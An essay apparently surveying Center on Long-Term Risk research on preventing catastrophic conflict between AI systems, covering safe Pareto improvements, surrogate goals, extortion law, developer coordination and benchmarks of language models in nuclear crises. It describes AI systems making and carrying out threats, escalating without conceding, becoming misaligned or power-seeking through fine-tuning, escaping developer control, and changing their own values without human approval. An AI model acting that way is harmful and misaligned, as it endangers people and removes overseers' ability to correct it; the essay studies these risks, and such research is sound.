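Every payoff in the paper game is half the original plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same strategic choice as before and have reason to choose the same way. No outcome is worse for either of them, and most are better. Observers can check afterwards whether the players kept their promises, so courts or the players' reputations could enforce the agreement. Both players have to agree in advance, but an extortionist may not want to.

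### Higher demands when conflict is cheaper

People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and SPIs could have a similar effect. In the worked example, a target that refused every surrogate threat would save the 14 it could otherwise expect to hand over, without harming anything it originally valued. The threatener would lose 9 each time it carried out a surrogate threat and gain nothing, so if it foresaw the refusals, it would go back to the original threat. AI systems may also become more aggressive without anyone planning it, if companies keep whichever ones bring in the most money and conflict has become less damaging.

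DiGiovanni expects agents to refuse an SPI unless they are confident that taking part won't lead the other side to demand more. One way to make this precise is participation independence, which holds when an agent demands the same as it would have if its counterpart had not taken part. DiGiovanni provisionally calls a different condition foreknowledge independence, which holds when the agent demands the same as it would have had it known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part. Suppose an agent demands 60 whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded 50 had it known beforehand that the counterpart would not. It satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

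Agents that choose renegotiation programs independently satisfy participation independence automatically, because neither can adjust its demand to the other's choice. With surrogate goals, the usual solution is to adopt the goal before making any other bargaining commitments. The agent then really cares about platinum spheres when it sets its demands, so it does not want to provoke anyone into making them.

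This could work for an AI system that takes over an entire negotiation at once. It is less convincing for a company that spends years training new systems, knowing that surrogate goals will protect it. Oesterheld has also raised this problem. Good intentions would not solve it, because the company may not notice its standards shifting.

### Which SPI, and compared with what

Agents may also disagree about which SPI to use. A might insist on a simulated war, which it would win 60 per cent of the time, while B insists on tossing a coin. Either method would be better than fighting, but if neither agent gives way, they fight. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of SPI on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players pay each other made SPIs available more often but also tended to make choosing between them harder, because payments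 can shift the gains from one player to the other.

Oesterheld points out a different difficulty, the "justification gap". Showing that an SPI beats the agents' default strategies doesn't show that it beats everything else they could do. Alice may do better with a surrogate goal than with her usual response to threats, but better still by committing never to pay. DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap with a transformation that improves on any strategies, not only the default ones. If Alice then finds a strategy she likes better, she can apply the transformation to it too.

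In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) developed such a transformation for agents that submit programs able to read each other. They proved that, under certain assumptions, each agent expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one. Renegotiation changes the outcome only if both sides would renegotiate to the same fallback, and in that case neither side loses.

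Programs that disagree over which safe Pareto improvement to use can each announce a set of fallbacks they would accept, then pick one from the overlap. An agent can include fallbacks that help itself while giving the other side no more than the greater of what it would have got anyway and what it would get by conceding completely. Such an offer shouldn't encourage the other side to bargain harder.

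If both agents do this, each gets at least as much as in its least favourite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither agent could do better without the other doing worse. In the paper's example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite, there is no meeting and both people get 0. The paper's result guarantees each person at least 1.

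How much this helps depends on how bad conflict is compared with giving in. In the first extortion example, the target lost 10 by giving in and 100 if the threat was carried out, so the guarantee would limit its loss to 10. But in the prize example, an agent that concedes everything gets nothing, which is worse for either side than fighting. A war would already satisfy the guarantee, so the result does nothing to prevent it. The result is much more useful against doomsday devices than against ordinary wasteful wars, which fits the concern about s-risks well.

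The assumptions are demanding. The agents must know each other's payoffs, choose their programs independently, and be able to check exactly how each program would have responded to different ones. They must also believe that nobody will punish them for offering a fallback, and offer one whenever doing so leaves them no worse off. DiGiovanni now says that the 2024 algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so a counterpart risks little by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but DiGiovanni has not formally confirmed this yet. Agents that avoid studying each other closely might also bargain harder against anyone who uses SPIs, which would undermine the belief that offering a fallback is safe.

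### Whether advanced AI would need any help

The literature has few concrete scenarios in which an SPI would change the outcome of a realistic conflict between AI systems. DiGiovanni offers historical precedents, including single combat in place of battle and "counting coup", a practice among Native Americans of the Great Plains in which warriors won honour by touching an enemy. These precedents suggest that people will sometimes accept a less destructive contest, but they relied on shared customs, which AI systems from rival developers may lack. DiGiovanni also plans to collect scenarios in which early decisions rule SPIs out. This collection would help, but it would not show how often SPIs would be needed.

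More fundamentally, work on this may not be needed now. If SPIs leave everyone better off, AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe should be able to discover and use them without help. DiGiovanni agrees that they probably will, but argues that this is not overwhelmingly likely, because people or earlier AI systems could remove the option or the incentive to use an SPI later (lock-out).

A sensible-looking safety rule could prevent AI systems from adopting surrogate goals. Suppose developers forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests letting the system adopt one without approval when it cannot reach any humans, and thinks this exception would add very little risk. Developers might still hesitate, since a system with bad goals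 could try to abuse any exception.

The incentive could disappear if agents made commitments in the wrong order. If an AI system fixed its demands before adopting a surrogate goal, it would have chosen them when it had nothing to fear from surrogate threats, and its counterparts might then refuse to cooperate. Conflict could also break out before anyone had put an SPI in place, although CLR gives this less weight because asking developers to keep the option of an SPI open is less controversial than asking them to use one.

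DiGiovanni gives no probability for lock-out, so the case for acting early rests mainly on how much harm a conflict could do. It also depends on which kind of independence counterparts would insist on. Later AI systems may be able to arrange participation independence for themselves, but if counterparts require foreknowledge independence, developers may have to plan for it while they are still deciding how their systems will bargain.

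## Other proposals, tests on current models, and whether the work is tractable

Most of the other proposals would take effect earlier than SPIs, before bargaining fails. They would remove something to fight over, make threats less profitable, or change what kind of agent bargains.

### Laws, treaties and politics

Laws against extortion reduce the incentive to make a threat. In the earlier example, Alice's threat to extract $1,000 is worth making if the chance that Bob pays is above one in three. If she also faces an expected fine of $400 for threatening him, that chance has to be above 60 per cent. An expected fine of $1,000 would leave her nothing to gain even if he were certain to pay.

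Baumann wants legal research on how to keep laws against extortion in force in radically different circumstances. Where no court has authority, a UN convention might outlaw the use of AI for threats. Both approaches need someone to catch and punish the threatener. A court can fine a company whose AI agent threatens a rival, but it can do little to a nuclear-armed state or an AI system that has escaped its developers' control, and these are the threateners most able to cause an s-risk. Baumann notes that the law must also cover all forms of suffering, but no current extortion statute was written to protect digital minds.

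*Research priorities for preventing threats* raises the idea of checking whether an agent is under threat before letting it hand over money or other resources. Suppose banks would stop nine out of ten such payments, and Alice would leave Bob's money alone whenever a bank stopped him. She would then need to be about 83 per cent sure that he would try to pay for the threat to be worth making. But if she would press her button even when a bank stopped him, the check would keep him from paying to avoid the harm, and it would protect him only if she knew about it before making the threat. Many concessions also involve no transfer that anyone could block, such as a state withdrawing its troops or a company quietly dropping a project.

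Space governance would act earlier still, by settling who may use which parts of space before anyone can fight over them. A treaty is probably easier to agree on while nobody knows who will get there first, but a state that later gains a large lead has a reason to reopen the deal, which is Powell's problem of shifting power. Enforcement would be harder than on Earth, since a message to even the nearest star takes more than four years. Baumann would also like to distribute future technology so that no single actor could create astronomical suffering, but sees no concrete way to do it. Spreading dangerous technology could also let more actors make threats.

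Political reform targets the people who would decide whether to escalate a conflict. Baumann argues that polarisation makes fair compromise harder and that tribalism makes conflicts worse, and mentions voting reform, public service broadcasting, citizens' assemblies and compulsory voting as possible remedies. A related proposal is to keep sadistic or psychopathic people out of high office. These reforms could be worth having for other reasons, but a reform would reduce s-risks only if it reduced polarisation, the effect lasted until powerful AI arrived, and the politicians it affected controlled what AI systems do in a crisis.

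### Compatible systems or one joint system

AI developers have a more direct influence. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that systems trained separately could end up with different ideas of an acceptable deal, much as people from different societies do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Torges cites experiments in which Western university students offered 42 to 48 per cent on average, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. A player used to offers near half might well reject an offer of a quarter. Some evidence suggests that people cooperate less well across cultures, but Torges considers it weak because distrust of strangers could explain it.

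Developers could try to make their systems compatible by agreeing on written guidelines for high-stakes bargaining, instructions for the people who approve an AI system's behaviour in training, or a formula for weighing the parties' interests. They could instead build one system together, so that there would be no second system to bargain with.

Either plan requires the developers to reach an agreement with each other. Torges thinks they may find this easier than their AI systems would, because they know less. Suppose one standard would give A's system a payoff of 60 and B's 40, another would give them the reverse, and having no standard would leave each with 20. If the developers know this, each holds out for the standard that favours its own system. If neither can tell which standard favours whom, each expects 50 from both standards and has no reason to hold out. This advantage shrinks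 as developers learn more about what their systems will want and how they will bargain.

Agreement is still not assured. If one developer is clearly ahead and has already chosen a standard, the others gain by copying it. In a close race, the developers may lock in different standards before seeing each other's choices. If they release a series of systems, each may accept some early clashes in the hope that its rival will adapt. Agreement is therefore most likely when one developer has a large lead, which is also when its system is least likely to encounter an equally capable one.

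Torges prefers a joint system, partly because it would be harder to back out of, but expects developers to find compatible standards easier to adopt. A shared standard is largely self-enforcing, while a merger needs a new organisation and may run into competition law. Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged to solve a coordination problem. CERN and Concorde were mainly ways to share costs. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, which is at least a step towards merging. A joint system would also concentrate a great deal of power, and the developers would have to agree on whose goals it should serve.

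A more modest idea is to let systems from different companies negotiate in tournaments before release, so that developers can find and fix clashes. Regulators could also require each new system to pass tests against existing ones in a closed environment. Torges warns that this might make races worse, since the earliest system would set the standard that later ones had to fit.

### Preventing AI that wants others to suffer

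Compatible standards would be of little use against a system that wants its opponent to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda on malevolent AI is meant to prevent such systems. Success would remove one reason for carrying out threats. It would also help in ordinary disputes, where spite narrows the range of acceptable deals.

Such motives may be hard to keep out of a model by filtering its training data. In one experiment on the Center's list, a researcher fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on expressions of unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. The data contained nothing obviously harmful, yet the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a standard set of questions 15.9 per cent of the time.

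One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction explicitly asking for the bad trait to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already explains the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt the trait in general. Tan and colleagues found that this greatly reduced several unwanted traits. Later work listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk found that prompts similar to the instruction could still bring the trait out. Giving safe examples a variety of ordinary prompts reduced this effect to the level of a model trained on clean data.

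Training a model to be less vengeful may also change other parts of its bargaining behaviour. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, also listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Hunter, Wen and colleagues strengthened particular traits in language models and measured what else changed. Models trained to claim that they were sentient often became more power-seeking, and no method reliably predicted such side effects.

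The agenda also doesn't address a large part of the original worry. An AI system with no desire to cause suffering could still carry out a threat because it had committed itself to doing so, and a malicious person could train a cruel system on purpose.

### What current models do in a crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The paper is the published form of Project Kahn, one of the environments in which CLR hopes to test models for SPI-related mistakes. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time,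 from options ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced one side's action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

No model ever made a concession or withdrew, even under severe pressure. At most, a model reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they announced. This fits Clifton's warning that credible threats can increase the losses from conflict, although the models could only build a reputation for following through and could not bind themselves to do so.

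Deadlines strongly affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models when there was no deadline but only a third when there was one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent with a deadline. A developer that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have been badly misled about it.

The design may account for some of the aggression. Every game ended with a winner, so the models may have treated the crisis as a contest in which a negotiated draw was worth little. Both sides also moved simultaneously, so neither could wait to see whether the other would back down.

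*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times by choosing from a fixed set of options, shuffled each time. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of those GLM-4.7 answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

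The answers were unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models more aggressive. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

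CLR's own tests have produced less so far. DiGiovanni plans to look for models that endorse irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, overlook an SPI where one would clearly help, or misunderstand what an SPI is. The tests would begin with ordinary chats and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. DiGiovanni gives no failure rates but observes informally that current models mostly reason badly about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) is a follow-up guide to the workflow and to what should count as an unambiguous mistake.

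These experiments are weak evidence about the agents that concern CLR. The models in the nuclear tests could not read each other's code, build a successor or make a binding promise, yet the theory of AI bargaining depends on such abilities. Newer models have already replaced the ones tested. And if a change of language or a second run can alter a model's answer, the model may have no stable bargaining disposition from which to predict the behavior of future agents. DiGiovanni also thinks it is unclear how well evidence from current systems will transfer, and expects clear SPI mistakes in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts. The results do count against the hope that ordinary training already gives models a reliable tendency to settle.

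### Whether to leave the problem to wiser successors

The main argument for waiting is that if alignment succeeds, future AI systems will want what their developers want, which presumably doesn't include a ruinous war. They will also understand bargaining better than anyone does now and have better tools for making promises. People working today don't know what those systems will look like, so they might do more good by working on alignment and leaving conflict to successors who can see the actual problem. If alignment fails, the systems might ignore any advice people left them on cooperation.

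Torges replies that bargaining can still fail when AI systems are aligned. Both governments in the Cuban Missile Crisis would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and they still came close to it. An AI system that faithfully serves one side would take on that side's conflicts with the other. The example shows that shared horror at an outcome is not a complete safeguard, but the crisis ended peacefully, so it is little evidence of how often such safeguards fail.

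Delegation may also come too late, because training or an early commitment may have fixed a wise successor's idea of an acceptable deal before it takes over. Torges adds that intelligence cannot remove the conflict of interest, because each way of choosing a fair division favours somebody. Two systems that disagree about fairness could look for a rule to settle the disagreement, but they would then have to bargain over the rule. Reasonable agents might escape this regress by discussing it until they found principles both could accept. Torges accepts that this could happen and doubts only that training is bound to produce agents who reason this way. People often settle disputes without first agreeing on a theory of fairness, so it seems that capable agents might well overcome the regress.

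Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni give two conditions for technical work on conflict to add something to work on alignment. The first is that AGIs would not avoid destructive conflict by default. The second is that alignment is either not enough to prevent the conflict or not needed to reduce it. Alignment would not be enough if, for instance, an aligned system made a disastrous commitment before it could consult its overseers, or if the overseers misunderstood the situation and approved the commitment. It would not be needed if developers who failed to give a system the right goals could still keep it from being spiteful. This last possibility answers part of the argument for waiting, since a misaligned system that would ignore advice may still keep some of the dispositions it acquired in training.

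CLR has moved partly towards the case for waiting. In *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (2026), DiGiovanni expects to leave most of the work of implementing SPIs to transformative AI systems and concentrates on preventing lock-out. Lock-out is more likely if leading AI companies pay little attention to the subject. Preventing it is a much smaller, and so more tractable, task than solving bargaining for all future agents, because it involves finding a few avoidable mistakes and persuading a small number of companies not to make them. How much this achieves depends on how many such mistakes there are and whether the companies would have caught them anyway, and neither is known.

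DiGiovanni also argues that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than fully solving alignment, and that extra effort may go further because so few people work on s-risks. Neglect makes another researcher more valuable only if there is useful work for them to do. There plainly is such work on developer guidelines and tests between companies, but it is harder to say what one more person could do about a treaty for other star systems.

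### Whether better cooperation is robustly beneficial

CRS calls better cooperation robustly beneficial, which suggests that it would help across a wide range of possible futures. This is plausible, since almost everyone loses from a war or a threat that is carried out. It is less certain that efforts to bring about cooperation are robustly beneficial, because they can go wrong.

One danger is that cooperative systems will be exploited. Payne describes an earlier tournament, run with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which proved catastrophic against hostile opponents, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative ones. If only careful developers train their systems to be accommodating, more ruthless systems may gain resources and influence. Better tools for making promises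 also make threats more credible. Cooperation among a few developers or governments could harm everyone left out, and Baumann worries separately that a totalitarian regime might become permanent.

SPIs avoid some of these problems because they leave each side's demands unchanged, but DiGiovanni warns that training changes meant to prevent lock-out could have large and harmful side effects. This is one reason CLR looks for narrow mistakes in reasoning instead of trying to change how models bargain in general.

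The Center on Long-Term Risk separately researches how to judge whether its own projects, including the work on SPIs and model personas, would reduce or increase s-risks. This can be hard to judge even in a simple case. Suppose a change in training would prevent 10 units of expected suffering if it worked and add 10 if it backfired, and the evidence only narrows the chance of backfiring to roughly 30 to 60 per cent. At 30 per cent the change prevents 4 units on average, but at 60 per cent it adds 2. Anyone who thinks it arbitrary to pick one number from the range cannot say whether the change is good or bad, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

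*Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), a paper by Kollin, Clifton and colleagues on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list, develops a response to this problem in which, roughly, a decision-maker sets aside the effects they are clueless about and decides on the rest. In one version, they leave out each beneficiary for whom they cannot tell which option is better. In the other, they find the largest groups of beneficiaries for which they can tell which option is better, and choose what is best for those groups. The main objection is that either version can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. The paper argues that a natural extension to sequences of choices prevents anyone from exploiting such a circle to make the decision-maker steadily worse off.

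The paper concludes that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over work aimed at the long-term future. This is awkward for CLR, since three of the paper's four authors also wrote much of the research on AI conflict and SPIs, which aims to prevent suffering that lies almost entirely in the far future. If nobody can tell whether a project would help or harm future minds, bracketing removes them from the decision, and the project must be judged by its effects on people and animals alive today. Someone who accepts bracketing could still support work on conflict by showing that a particular measure is clearly beneficial even in the long run. Letting an AI system adopt a surrogate goal when it cannot contact any humans is a better candidate than training all systems to be more cooperative, because it changes behaviour only in rare emergencies and so has fewer ways to backfire.
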